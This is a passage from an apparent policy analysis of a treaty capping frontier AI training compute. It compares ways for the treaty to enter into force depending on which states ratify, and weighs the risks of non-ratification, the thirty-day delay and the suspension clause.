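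| Case | Wait for all | Pure Tlatelolco waiver | Sample clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both powers ratify | Binds nobody until the three smaller holders ratify | Every duty binds each power from its own waiver | Both report and inspect each other, and the cap binds both 30 days after the second ratifies |
| Only the United States | Binds nobody | Every duty, including the cap, binds the United States. China is free | The United States registers chips and gives notice of runs. No cap, and no inspections without a second party |
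| Only China | Binds nobody | Every duty, including the cap, binds China. The United States is free | China registers chips and gives notice of runs. No cap, and no inspections without a second party |
| Only middle powers | Binds nobody | Every duty binds them. Both powers are free | They report and inspect each other. No cap for anyone |
| A new holder arises later | All five required states stay bound unless they withdraw. The new holder is free | Both powers stay bound, but either can cancel its waiver and leave the same day. The new holder is free | Both powers keep reporting and inspecting, and either can suspend the cap. The new holder is free |

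The sample clause works best when both powers want a cap but neither will go first. It lets the treaty take effect without the smaller holders, and neither power has to trust the other to file a waiver. The two could get the same result under the Tlatelolco clause by filing waivers on the same day, as Argentina and Chile did when they joined, but they would have to arrange that themselves.

This arrangement fails if the United States, China or both refuse to ratify. Either can keep the cap from ever taking effect, and that is the most likely outcome for now because Trump opposes AI regulation. If both refused, the middle powers would have registers and inspectors but hardly any frontier training to inspect. If the United States ratified alone, its register might be accurate, but no other government would have the right to check it. Allies could gain that right by ratifying too, but Beijing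 might not believe their findings.

The thirty days before the cap starts are another weak point, because they would give each power time for two more runs of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s. Starting the cap immediately would prevent those runs, but if both powers ratified on the same day, neither would have registered its chips. A ban on new large runs during the thirty days would help, though inspectors might not yet be in place to check compliance.

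Paragraph 5 could do the most harm. If a third country passed the level in the annex and the United States suspended its cap in response, China would almost certainly do the same. The two leading powers would then be racing each other again because of a country well behind both. Requiring both to agree before either could suspend its cap would make this less likely, but a government that felt threatened could still leave the treaty, which under paragraph 3 would end the cap for everyone.
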